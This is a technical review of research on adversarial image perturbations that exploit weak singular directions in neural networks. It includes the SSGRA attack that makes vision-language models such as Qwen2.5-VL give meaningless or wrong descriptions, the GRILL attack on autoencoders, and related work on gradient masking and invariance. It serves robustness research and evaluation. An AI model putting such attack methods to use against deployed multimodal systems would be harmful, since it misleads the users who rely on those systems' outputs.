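They tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 at seven perturbation budgets from 0.002 to 0.005. At the lower end, the models' answers still resembled the original ones under all the attacks, and at the upper end, the differences between attacks became clear. Each combination of attack and budget covered 100 ImageNet photographs, always with the prompt "What is shown in the image?" Each attack ran for 1,000 steps with the learning rate that had worked best of five tried.

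The attacks were white-box and untargeted, which means that they did not aim for a particular wrong answer. SSGRA competed against six others of this kind:

- BSA turns the representations in each block away from the clean ones.
- The Feature Discrepancy Attack (FDA) maximizes the difference between clean and altered intermediate representations.
- The Self-Supervised Perturbation Attack (SSPA) does the same with the features of a pretrained model.
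- The Dispersion Reduction Attack (DRA) reduces the variance of the features until they are hard to tell apart.
- The cross-entropy attack (CE) raises the model's loss.
- The Entropy-Guided Attack (EGA) makes the model's output as uncertain as possible.

Two scores measure how closely the model's answer to the altered image matches its answer to the clean one, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Suppose the clean answer is "a red ambulance on a street" and the answer to the altered image is "a car crash on a wet street". The longest shared sequence is "a, on, a, street", which makes up 4/7 of the second answer (the precision) and 4/6 of the first (the recall). The harmonic mean of these, the F1 score, is 0.62, although the answers describe different things.

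BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model, RoBERTa-large, converts each word or word fragment into a vector that depends on its context. The score matches each vector from one answer with the most similar vector from the other and averages the similarities, again giving a precision, a recall and an F1. BERTScore varied much less than ROUGE-L in these experiments. Every competing attack had an average F1 between 0.84 and 0.96 on all three models, so even a small percentage change can be meaningful.

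The gains below are the largest reductions in F1 compared with the strongest competing attack at the same budget. The last two columns give the average ROUGE-L F1 at the largest budget, 0.005.

| Model | Gain in BERTScore | Gain in ROUGE-L | Strongest competitor | SSGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.74% | 95.57% | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.46% | 18.90% | 0.291 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.80% | 3.07% | 0.228 | 0.221 |

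For Qwen2.5-VL, the preprint's text gives an even larger ROUGE-L gain of 97.93%, but the underlying scores of 0.232 and 0.028 give 87.93%. The gains on this model were large at every budget, starting at 7.90% for BERTScore and 30.50% for ROUGE-L. On LLaVA-1.5, the gains mostly grew with the budget. They were small on Gemma 3, where a competing attack did better at some budgets. SSGRA was also not especially compute-intensive, and on Qwen2.5-VL it needed less than half as many arithmetic operations as BSA.

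The models failed in different ways. With a budget of 0.003, Qwen2.5-VL's description of a coastal scene became meaningless, though it stayed mostly correct under the other attacks. LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of an ambulance as an unrelated car crash, and Gemma 3 identified a flower as "Green Slime/Fizz Pop Rocks". A fluent description of the wrong scene would usually share some common words with the original answer, so Qwen2.5-VL's ROUGE-L score of 0.010 suggests that SSGRA often made the model's answers meaningless rather than just making it mistake one object for another.

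Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues argue that the attack has less to exploit in Gemma 3 because a smaller share of its layers have very small singular values. A singular value below 0.001 occurs in about an eighth of the non-attention layers they examined in Gemma 3, compared with about a quarter in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. This fits the weak result on Gemma 3, but it does not explain why SSGRA gained so much more on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5, which has a slightly higher share of such layers.

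### Drift towards the bottom subspaces

A successful attack on the bottom subspaces doesn't show that other attacks work the same way. To check whether they do, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran BSA, which has no alignment term, on 100 images with a budget of 0.005. They measured Ψ before and after the attack for the top ten and bottom ten right singular vectors of selected layers.

In the gate and up matrices of the feed-forward networks, alignment with the bottom ten directions increased, while alignment with the top ten stayed the same or fell. The attention layers did not show this pattern, and they suggest this is probably because attention transforms its input in a more complex way. They conclude that untargeted attacks naturally push representations towards the subspaces where layers attenuate information, and that SSGRA is stronger because it is designed to do so.

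An attack can consistently increase a token's alignment with the near-null directions without that increase causing the wrong answer, because the increase may be too small. If an attack on Qwen2.5-VL raised a token's alignment with the bottom ten directions from the random average of 0.3% to 3%, the part of the token outside those directions would become only 1.4% shorter, and the layer would still pass on nearly all of the signal. The alignment would have to reach about 75% to halve the length of that part.

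The drift also has a simpler possible explanation. BSA turns tokens away from their original directions. If a trained model's tokens normally have less than 0.3% of their squared length in the bottom ten directions, almost any large disturbance would bring them closer to the random average and so raise Ψ. The preprint doesn't report the same measurement for random disturbances of equal size, or for ten directions from the middle of the spectrum. Either comparison would help to separate this effect from a specific pull towards the bottom.

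They also tracked alignment during the attack on Gemma 3. For each transformer block, they created an altered image that minimized the cosine similarity between the block's clean and altered outputs, and they measured Ψ in all the vision and language layers. The published curves cover two images and come from the first block that processes image and text together. For both images, alignment with the bottom singular vectors rose gradually during the attack, while alignment with the top ones barely changed or fell slightly. Two images chosen as representative cannot show how common this gradual rise is, and Gemma 3 is also the model on which SSGRA had the smallest advantage.

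### The conclusion they draw

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues conclude that the bottom subspaces are "a previously overlooked spectral attack surface" in transformer-based VLMs. Their evidence includes the comparison with other attacks, the observed drift, and ablations on Qwen2.5-VL. In the ablations, the attack was weaker without the alignment term and did only minor damage when aimed at the top subspaces. They do not reject the case against large singular values, and they propose controlling near-null directions in addition to limiting the spectral norm. However, they did not train a model this way to test whether it would be more robust.

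They state as a limitation that all their attacks are white-box and untargeted. They leave it to future work to test whether the approach also applies to black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals, and to perturbations computed on one model and used against another. They also want a way to choose the layers without trying each one on validation images.

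## The case that small singular values hide vulnerability

Small singular values may also matter because they affect an attacker's gradients. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *GRILL*, a year before the attack on vision-language models appeared. They studied autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Ordinary attacks on these networks often settled on a weak perturbation even though the same budget allowed far more damaging ones. On this view, near-zero singular values make a fragile network look robust in tests rather than causing its fragility.

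### What happens to the gradient

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, the gradient at the layer's input is Wᵀg. The component of Wᵀg along the right singular vector vᵢ is

vᵢ·(Wᵀg) = (Wvᵢ)·g = σᵢ(uᵢ·g)

A layer with a near-null direction therefore passes back almost no gradient along it, however strongly the loss depends on the output direction uᵢ.

Several such layers compound the effect. If a gradient of (1, 1, 1) passes back through three copies of the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001), it becomes (10, 1, 0.001), then (100, 1, 0.000001) and finally (1000, 1, 0.000000001). The first entry is a trillion times as large as the third. This case is extreme because the near-null directions of all three layers coincide, whereas real weight matrices mix the directions. Skip connections also preserve the gradient. With one around each layer, the final result is about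 (1331, 8, 1.003).

A tiny gradient doesn't necessarily stop an attack. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient a billion times smaller gives the same perturbation. Adam, the optimizer that GRILL and its competitors use, divides each entry by a running average of its recent size. This cancels any uniform shrinking until the entries approach the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

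An imbalance between directions is harder to overcome. Suppose a network takes a two-pixel image and stretches the direction (1, 1) by 10 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.001. If both outputs matter equally for the loss, the gradient is proportional to (10.001, 9.999). Both entries are positive, so the sign method changes the two pixels equally, and the perturbation has no component along the near-null direction (1, −1).

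In a purely linear network, this would barely weaken the attack, because the layers shrink a perturbation along that direction by the same factor as the gradient. A weak gradient hides a vulnerability only if the network responds differently further away from the image. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 0.001 along some direction until the perturbation reaches 0.05, where a ReLU output switches on and the rate jumps to 100. A perturbation of 0.1 then raises the loss by about 5, though the gradient at the original image predicts a rise of only 0.0001. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues rely on such a change in their proof. The extra damage comes after the perturbation leaves the region where the layers are ill-conditioned.

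### Networks that only appear robust

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial perturbations exist but a network's gradients don't help find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on masking. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits under which each defence was said to be secure.

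Some of the defences contained steps without a usable derivative, and others added randomness. A third group fed a network's output back into it many times, which amounts to a very deep network whose gradients can vanish or explode. This group comes closest to compounding small singular values, although Athalye and colleagues did not trace the vanishing or exploding gradients to the singular values of particular layers.

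They also list warning signs of gradient masking. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so something is wrong if the black-box attack does better. It is also suspicious if random guessing finds perturbations that a gradient attack missed, or if a much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows with a counterexample that a network can pass these checks and still mask its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which suits near-null directions because a singular value can be small without being zero.

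Researchers had already studied the same product of matrices in work on training, which also sends gradients backwards through the layers. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, studied networks in which all singular values of the Jacobian from input to output are close to 1. This property, dynamical isometry, is stricter than requiring the mean squared singular value to be close to 1. The matrix diag(1.41, 1, 0.001) has a mean squared singular value of about 1, but it shrinks any gradient along its third direction by a factor of 1,000. Deep networks with dynamical isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than those without it.

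Pennington and colleagues also found that ReLU networks cannot achieve dynamical isometry. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) reports that skip connections make it achievable with any activation function. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward layer, so small singular values in their individual weight matrices are weak evidence of masking.

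### Binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found a clear case of masking in binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step form of the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on a set of small colour images from 94.46% to zero. It reduced a binary version's accuracy from 93.18% to 26.98%, or to 17.91% with 20 random restarts.

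Two warning signs showed that this robustness was not real. More steps did not improve the attack, and perturbations computed on the ordinary network worked better than those computed on the binary network. But varying the budget revealed no sign of masking.

To find the cause, Gupta and Ajanthan split the gradient into two factors:

∇ₓℓ = ψJ

J is the Jacobian from the pixels to the class scores, and the error signal ψ is the difference between the network's class probabilities and the correct answer. Small singular values in J can weaken the gradient, but so can high confidence in the correct class, which brings ψ close to zero. For example, if a network gives the correct class a score of 20 and the only other class a score of 0, the other class has a probability of about 0.000000002, so there is almost no error signal.

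To fix this, they multiply all the scores by a constant β before converting them into probabilities. With β = 0.1, the scores in the example become 2 and 0, and the second class's probability rises to 12%, while the predicted label stays the same. In the binary ResNet-18, rescaling reduced accuracy under attack from 26.98% to zero. Rescaling doesn't change the weights, so the network was already fragile before it was applied.

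Small singular values do not seem to have been the main cause. Before rescaling, the singular values of J averaged 35.3 in the binary network, compared with 8.1 in the ordinary one, while the error signal had an average length of only 0.006. Rescaling brought the average singular value down to about 1 and raised the error signal to 0.54. An average can hide a few tiny values. But as Gupta and Ajanthan acknowledge, rescaling cannot help in directions where the singular value is zero, and their attack still succeeded almost completely. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues cite this work as a case of near-zero singular values degrading gradients, but its measurements fit overconfidence better.

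### How GRILL keeps a usable gradient

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that code. The code is shorter than the image, so the encoder always has exact null directions, and training can add near-null ones. An autoencoder has no class scores, so rescaling them cannot help here.

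Attackers usually maximize either the distance between the clean and altered reconstructions (an output attack) or the distance between the two latent codes (a latent attack). The gradient of an output attack passes back through the decoder and the encoder, and a single ill-conditioned layer in either can weaken it. The gradient of a latent attack skips the decoder but still passes through every layer of the encoder.

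GRILL, short for Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers, measures the distance between the clean and altered representations after every layer. If δₖ is the distance after layer k, n is the number of layers and δ* is the distance between the reconstructions, the attack maximizes

δ* · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁)

The gradient of δₖ passes through only the first k layers. If the eighth of ten layers is ill-conditioned, the gradients of δ₁ to δ₇ reach the pixels without passing through it.

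Writing S for the sum in brackets, the product rule gives the gradient of the whole expression:

∇(δ*S) = S∇δ* + δ*∇S

Suppose δ* is 0.01 with a gradient of size 0.001, and S is 50 with a gradient of size 200. An output attack can follow only the gradient of size 0.001. In GRILL, the first term has size 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 and the second has size 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the intermediate layers supply most of the signal.

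Adding δ* and S would also have kept the gradient large, but the reconstruction would then contribute 0.001 against 200 and have almost no effect on the attack. With the product, the ratio is 1 to 40 instead of 1 to 200,000. A product rises by 1% whenever either factor rises by 1%, so the reconstruction keeps its influence however small δ* is. The gradient does vanish if δ* and S are both zero, as they are at the clean image, but GRILL never returns there because it always uses the full perturbation budget.

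### Results on autoencoders

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on autoencoders for face photographs, mainly with universal perturbations. They evaluated each attack on 2,000 images and tried three distance measures in the loss. The table shows the average output distortion at the largest budget in the 2025 version, the gains calculated from those averages, and the gains from the 2026 revision.

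| Autoencoder | Very small singular values | Strongest baseline, 2025 | GRILL, 2025 | Gain, 2025 | Gain, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | in several layers | 8.16 | 60.26 | 638% | 38.11% to 56.66% |
| DiffAE | in the encoder's last layer | 89.05 | 99.94 | 12% | 13.89% to 16.31% |
| TC-VAE | moderately small only | 9.61 | 11.61 | 21% | up to 12.66% |
| β-VAE | moderately small only | 9.08 | 12.76 | 41% | about level |

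The revision also covers a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, and GRILL did about as well as the baselines on it. For NVAE, the 2025 version reports a gain of at most 52.02%, but that figure compares GRILL's two best variants with each other. GRILL's distortion was 3.3 to 8.5 times as large as the strongest baseline's.

NVAE provides the best support for the masking account. Its training limits the largest singular values but not the smallest, and several of its layers have singular values close to zero. When the perturbation budget rose from 0.035 to 0.05, the distortion caused by the best baseline attack increased only from 5.67 to 8.16, while the distortion caused by GRILL increased from 18.72 to 60.26. Anyone who tested NVAE with only the baseline attacks would have badly overestimated its robustness.

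The other models fit less well. In the 2025 version, GRILL gained more on β-VAE and TC-VAE than on DiffAE, although none of the three has severe ill-conditioning throughout. The revised gains follow conditioning more closely, but TC-VAE remains an exception, and Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say its gain points to benefits beyond gradient repair. For example, disturbing many layers at once could be a good strategy even when the gradients are healthy. β-VAE's large gain also disappeared in the revised version, which suggests that the result depends on details of the comparison as well as on the weights.

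They also plotted histograms of the gradient's entries for NVAE. The latent attack's values clustered tightly around zero, while GRILL's were more spread out. The spread alone means little, since multiplying a loss by 1,000 would make the gradient's histogram 1,000 times wider but leave Adam's steps almost unchanged. GRILL's histograms also had lower kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate. Rescaling doesn't affect kurtosis, so this is better evidence that GRILL changes the shape of the gradient.

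In a further experiment, they gave ill-conditioned layers less weight in the sum S. This strengthened the attack on NVAE and made little difference on DiffAE, as expected under the masking account. If the ill-conditioned layers were the best targets, the attack should have weakened.

The adaptive attacks target models defended with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random sampling method. The attacker knows about the defence and includes it in the optimization. GRILL did more damage than the strongest baseline at every budget on all four models. The defence generally reduced the distortion, but hardly at all on NVAE, which Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute to that model's severe ill-conditioning. These results show that GRILL's advantage persists under a defence, but they don't show that small singular values cause it, because randomness alone can mask gradients.

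### What the product contributes

The 2025 version lets readers compare GRILL with Latent Gradient Restoration (LGR), a simpler product that multiplies the reconstruction distance by the latent distance and leaves out the other layers. On β-VAE, LGR beat the strongest baseline by 4% to 8%. On TC-VAE, it did worse than the ordinary output attack at the three largest budgets, with a distortion of 8.22 against 9.61 at the largest. GRILL reached 11.61 at that budget, so most of its advantage on TC-VAE must come from the additional layers.

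This also weakens a proof in the paper's appendix that, as the decoder's smallest singular value approaches zero, the product attack does at least as much damage as the output attack. The proof establishes only that the product keeps a stronger gradient, and a stronger gradient can still lead to a less damaging perturbation. TC-VAE is not the extreme case covered by the proof, but it shows that the conclusion doesn't hold in general.

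Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran the attacks on NVAE and DiffAE on the encoder alone because decoding takes so much computation. For these two models, they compared GRILL only with latent attacks, not with an output attack. The largest gains are therefore weak evidence on whether multiplying by the reconstruction distance repairs a weak gradient from the decoder.

### Where the two accounts disagree

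The masking account and the attack-surface account can both be true of the same network, because a layer attenuates representations and gradients along the same directions. An early layer could weaken the gradient that an ordinary attack needs to push a representation into the bottom subspace of a later layer. SSGRA, the attack on vision-language models, would then benefit both from specifying the damaging directions and from measuring alignment before the layer can weaken the signal.

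The accounts differ on what a better search would achieve. If masking is the full explanation, small singular values only make good perturbations harder to find, and a sufficiently strong optimizer with an ordinary loss should match GRILL and SSGRA. It could use many random restarts, search without gradients, or start from a perturbation that GRILL has already found. Larger steps would probably not be enough, because PGD never reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero even when Gupta and Ajanthan tuned the step size extensively.

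Existing results give some evidence of failed searches. On TC-VAE at the largest budget, an output attack that directly maximized Euclidean distance reached an average distortion of 8.58, while GRILL reached 11.61 by the same measure. Unless the output attack's universal perturbation transferred badly to new images, the attack must have stopped at a poor solution. This comparison is the best way to detect a failed search, but it isn't available for NVAE, the model with the worst conditioning, because the baselines there maximized the distance between latent codes.

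On autoencoders, a perfect output attack would close the gap under either account, because no other attack can exceed the maximum of the quantity it optimizes. Vision-language models allow a sharper test because their scores compare the wording of answers, and none of the attacks maximizes those scores directly. If SSGRA still beat a thoroughly optimized ordinary attack there, masking could not explain all of its lead. If the lead disappeared, the attack-surface account would hold only if the stronger ordinary attack also pushed representations into the bottom subspaces.

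## The case that near-null directions make a network ignore change

The simplest objection to the near-null hypothesis is that changes a layer erases cannot affect its output, so near-null directions protect a network. Other researchers reply that a network also fails when it ignores a change that should alter its answer.

### Harmless perturbations

Chen and colleagues call perturbations in a layer's null space harmless. They prove that any perturbation splits into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part affects the layer's output. For the layer diag(10, 1, 0), the perturbations (0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 50) change the output by the same amount, although the second is 500 times as long as the first. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

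By the same reasoning, a token can become more aligned with a near-null direction without the layer losing useful signal. If an attacker adds 10 to the third entry of the token (2, 1, 2), its alignment with the bottom direction of the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001) rises from 44% to 97%, but the output only changes from (20, 1, 0.002) to (20, 1, 0.012). For the hypothesis of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues to hold, the first two entries must shrink. The attack could shrink them directly, or a normalization layer could shrink them when it scales the enlarged token to a standard size.

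Harmless perturbations can be large enough to hide what an image shows. Chen and colleagues added them to small colour photographs so that a user could send private images to a classifier on someone else's server. The accuracy of their ResNet-50 didn't change, whereas random noise intended to give similar privacy reduced it by 32.46%. The harmless perturbations disguised the images better than the noise did by one measure of visual similarity, but worse by another.

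These perturbations are harmless only to the network whose weights they come from. When Chen and colleagues added one network's harmless perturbations to the input of a second network, the second network's outputs changed significantly. They propose using this to identify models.

### Null spaces in vision transformers

In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for similar directions in vision transformers. The first layer of one version of ViT-small turns patches of 3,072 pixel values into tokens with 384 entries, which leaves 2,688 exact null directions. In a version of ViT-base, both numbers are 768, so the layer's shape doesn't guarantee any null directions, but they still found two. The first layer of ViT-large with 16-by-16-pixel patches has none.

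The later blocks are not linear and have no null space in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues instead searched for noise v that they could add to the tokens of any image with little effect. Their search minimized

(average change in the class scores) − λ log ‖v‖

where the second term stops the noise from shrinking to zero. It found noise of various lengths that barely affected the predictions. When they shuffled the entries of v, which preserves its length but changes its direction, the predictions became much worse.

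They then trained the networks to ignore larger noise of this kind. Every 40 steps, they generated new noise that changed the output probabilities by no more than a small threshold, and added it to the tokens during training. The table gives ViT-small's accuracy in percent. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and DamageNet is a collection of ready-made adversarial images.

| Further training | Unaltered images | FGSM | DamageNet |
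|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.19 | 13.79 | 29.82 |
| Approximate null-space noise | 77.47 | 25.95 | 32.43 |
| Random noise | not given | 23.18 | 29.61 |
| Adversarial training (Madry) | 70.53 | 39.37 | 49.91 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 74.02 | 38.85 | 36.28 |

During training, the network became able to ignore larger noise and also became more robust. If weak directions were the main source of vulnerability, one would expect its robustness to fall. However, random noise produced about three quarters of the gain against FGSM, and both kinds of adversarial training worked better against the two attacks. For a ViT-base that already had strong adversarial training, the average score across all tests rose only from 43.41 to 43.61.

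The experiment is also weak evidence about individual weight matrices. An encoder can suppress noise even if none of its layers has a near-null direction. For example, if each of ten layers halves a change, the encoder reduces it by a factor of about 1,000.

### A digit that changes while its label stays

Calling a perturbation harmless assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same. A large enough change can alter what a picture shows, and then the network ought to respond. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a handwritten 0 and a fully connected network. They moved the image a distance λ along vₙ, the direction with the smallest singular value:

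W(x + λvₙ) = Wx + λσₙuₙ

If σₙ is close to zero, the last term stays small even when λ is large. They used λ = 20, which would change each of the image's 784 pixels by about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly.

The altered picture looked clearly different from the original, but the network still labelled it 0 with a confidence of 0.999. A network of the same design, trained with a penalty on ill-conditioned weights, gave that label a confidence of only 0.105. Some pixel values were outside the valid range, and after Singh and colleagues clipped them to between 0 and 1, the confidences were 0.916 for the first network and 0.454 for the second. Clipping changes the perturbation's direction so that it no longer lies along vₙ, which probably explains why the first network became slightly less confident and the gap between the two narrowed.

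Singh and colleagues consider the second network's response more sensible, but they compared the networks on only one image. Both networks also seem to have received the same altered picture, which followed only the first network's weakest direction. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a second network would react to such a perturbation even if it had equally weak directions elsewhere. The second network very likely had such weak directions, because the fully connected networks in Singh and colleagues' main experiments pass 784 pixels to 256 units, which leaves at least 528 exact null directions regardless of any penalty. A fairer test would move the image along each network's own weakest direction.

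If people would still read the altered picture as a 0, the first network gave the right answer and the second made the mistake.

This demonstration is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack, because the image changed a great deal and the answer stayed the same. SSGRA, the attack on vision-language models, changes the answer without changing any pixel by more than 0.005. A change of 0.71 per pixel is about 140 times that limit.

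### Images with identical features

*Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2022) studies feature collisions, which are pairs of different inputs for which a layer produces exactly the same output. All later layers then receive identical values, so the network's final outputs are identical too. Li and colleagues described approximate collisions in 2019 and attributed them to activation functions. ReLU, for example, turns both −1 and −5 into 0. Ozbulak and colleagues show that the weights alone can cause exact collisions, whatever the activation function. If φ is a null vector of a layer, the representations h and h + φ collide.

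They counted the weight matrices with at least one null direction in networks for several vision tasks. The table shows some of the image classifiers.

| Network | Weight matrices with null directions | Null directions in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 299 |
| VGG-16 | 93% | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 66% | 84 |
| ViT-Large | 47% | 0 |
| ViT-Base | 36% | 13 |

An attacker can add a null vector of the first layer directly to the pixels, as long as the pixel values stay valid. Using a null vector of a later layer is harder, because the attacker has to find an image whose features differ from the original image's by that vector. The weights of VGG-16 and ViT-Large allow only this harder kind of collision.

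A classifier that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 class scores has to give many different images the same output, and it should do so for images that differ only in irrelevant details. Such a collision is an error only when the two images should get different outputs, and counting null directions does not measure how often that happens.

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that collisions make adversarial examples more dangerous, because adversarial examples can also have colliding features. Chen and colleagues' decomposition shows how this could work. If a small perturbation fools a network, it will still fool it after the attacker adds any harmless perturbation, so one successful attack yields many others. But the first attack must use directions the network responds to.

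### Excessive invariance

A network is invariant to a change if its output stays the same. Ozbulak and colleagues credit the discovery of invariance-based adversarial examples to Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They describe an attacker altering an image until the network's output is identical, or almost identical, to its output for a genuine image in the dataset. Other researchers have used such examples to get around adversarial defences.

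Tramèr and colleagues studied the trade-off between invariance and sensitivity in 2020. Suppose, for example, that adding one stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and that the stroke changes the image by a length of 4. If training forces a network to give the same answer for every change up to a length of 5, the network must still answer "1" when the stroke is added. It would pass a test of robustness to small perturbations because it ignores a change that alters the correct answer.

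A near-null direction can make a network ignore a change like this even without that training. If the stroke lay along the third direction of the example layer, the layer would shrink its length from 4 to 0.004. A method that makes a network less sensitive in every direction could therefore make it less vulnerable to small perturbations but more likely to ignore changes that matter.

### Features missing from the decision

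Discarding information can also indirectly make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that neural networks often base their decisions on only some of the available features. An attacker then has to change only those features.

For example, suppose each input has 100 entries and the two class means are (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1). One classifier adds up all the entries and checks whether the sum is positive. To fool it at the first mean, an attacker has to reduce the sum from 100 to 0. The shortest way is to subtract 1 from every entry, which is a perturbation of length √100 = 10. A second classifier checks only whether the first entry is positive. It also labels both means correctly, but an attacker can reach its boundary from the first mean by subtracting 1 from that entry,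 which is a perturbation of length 1.

Both classifiers have 99 null directions, because each turns 100 numbers into a single score. The first classifier's null directions are perpendicular to the difference between the class means, so it discards nothing that separates the classes. The second classifier's null directions contain 99% of the squared length of that difference. The number of directions a network erases therefore matters less than how much of the difference between the classes lies along them. This fits work by Melamed and colleagues, who made networks more robust by weakening their response in directions where the training data did not vary.

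Small but non-zero singular values have a similar effect. Suppose that a layer keeps the first entry at full size and multiplies the other 99 by σ, and that the next layer adds everything up. The distance from the first mean to the boundary is then

(1 + 99σ) / √(1 + 99σ²)

This is 10 for σ = 1, about 7.7 for σ = 0.1 and only 1.1 for σ = 0.001. However, the next layer could restore the balance by multiplying the weakened entries by 1/σ, so a near-null direction removes a feature from the decision only if later layers do not amplify that feature.

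The example also depends on how one measures the perturbation. If the attack limits the change to each entry, as most image attacks do, the two classifiers are equally robust, because both require a change of 1 in at least one entry. The gap returns if the single feature mixes many entries. If 55 entries have a weight of 0.1 and the other 45 have a weight of −0.1, the boundary is still at a Euclidean distance of 1, but an attacker can reach it by changing each entry by 0.1.

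Gao and colleagues prove that a similar gap arises in linear networks trained on random data. Their first theorem covers d training inputs, each with its own label and d entries drawn from a normal distribution. It assumes that the network's score for a class is exactly 1 at that class's training input and 0 at all the others. Because the score is zero at d − 1 random inputs, it doesn't change along any direction they span, so it depends on only one remaining direction. A typical input has a length of about √d, but its component along that direction has a typical size of about 1.

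An attacker can therefore change the label with a perturbation whose length doesn't grow with d. A classifier that picks the nearest training input can withstand perturbations of length up to about √(d/2), or 71 for d = 10,000, so the network's robustness can be as low as about 1/√d of the best possible. Further theorems extend the result to networks with more linear layers and to two classes that together contain 2ᵈ inputs.

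The result for non-linear networks is weaker. It applies only in a small region around an input, where the gradient approximates the network well. To obtain the same gap, Gao and colleagues also model the gradients and the difference between the classes as independent random vectors. This is a strong assumption, because training should at least partly align the gradients with the differences between classes. A broader argument does not need this assumption, but it requires the gradient to have roughly the same size along the paths it compares.

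Their small experiments agree with the theory. They trained linear networks on inputs with 12 entries and analysed 18 that classified all the training data correctly and had learned roughly the predicted direction. On average, these networks could withstand perturbations 36% as large as the best classifier could, close to the predicted 33%. A gradient attack fooled ReLU networks with 17 inputs using perturbations of about 0.8, whereas fooling the best classifier would have required 5.2. These tests used artificial data designed to match the theory, so they are only weak evidence about large models trained on photographs.

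Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its size. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier without constant terms by ten makes its singular values ten times as large but does not move its decision boundary. Their explanation therefore differs from the one based on large singular values, although under both an attacker would use directions the network responds to.

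If near-null directions contribute to feature compression, they remove useful features before any attack begins. This differs from the idea that an attack pushes a representation into the bottom subspaces, because the attacker doesn't need to increase alignment with them. Researchers could test this on clean images by measuring how much of the difference between classes lies in each layer's bottom subspace and checking whether later layers recover it.

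## How a small image change could exploit a near-null direction

A layer suppresses input along its near-null directions, so adding a perturbation there does little. But if the signal the network needs already lies along a near-null direction, the layer's output will be so weak that a small perturbation along a strong direction can overwhelm it. If the signal lies elsewhere, the attacker has to move it into a near-null direction, as SSGRA, the attack on vision-language models, tries to do. Either way, the damage depends on what the rest of the network does with the weak output.

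### Relative sensitivity

The usual argument for large singular values compares the change in the output with the size of the perturbation. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, measure both changes in relative terms. For a function f, an input x and a perturbation δ, they define

R = (‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) / (‖δ‖ / ‖x‖)

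If R is 5, changing the input by 1% changes the output by 5%. This measure motivates a training method that keeps each layer's singular values close together.

For a linear layer, f(x) = Wx and the output changes by Wδ, so

R = (‖Wδ‖ / ‖δ‖) · (‖x‖ / ‖Wx‖)

The first factor is at most σ₁, and an attacker reaches this bound by perturbing along the top singular direction. The worst case for a given signal x is therefore σ₁‖x‖ / ‖Wx‖. It is largest when x lies along the weakest singular direction, because the layer then shrinks x almost to zero.

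Suppose the signal (0, 0, 1) enters the example layer diag(10, 1, 0.001), and the attacker adds (0.1, 0, 0). The layer turns the signal into 0.001 along the third axis and the perturbation into 1 along the first. A relative change of 0.1 in the input becomes a relative change of 1,000 in the output, so R is 10,000, the layer's condition number. If the signal lies along the first axis and the perturbation along the third, R is 0.0001.

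For linear maps, the worst case equals the condition number only if the signal lies entirely along the weakest direction, although Savostianova and colleagues write that it always does. For the signal (1, 1, 1), the worst case is only 1.7. Even a small component along a strong direction greatly lowers the worst case. If a fraction a of the signal's squared length lies along the third axis and the rest along the first, the worst case is about 1/√(1 − a) until a gets extremely close to 1. It is 10 when a is 99% and 100 when a is 99.99%.

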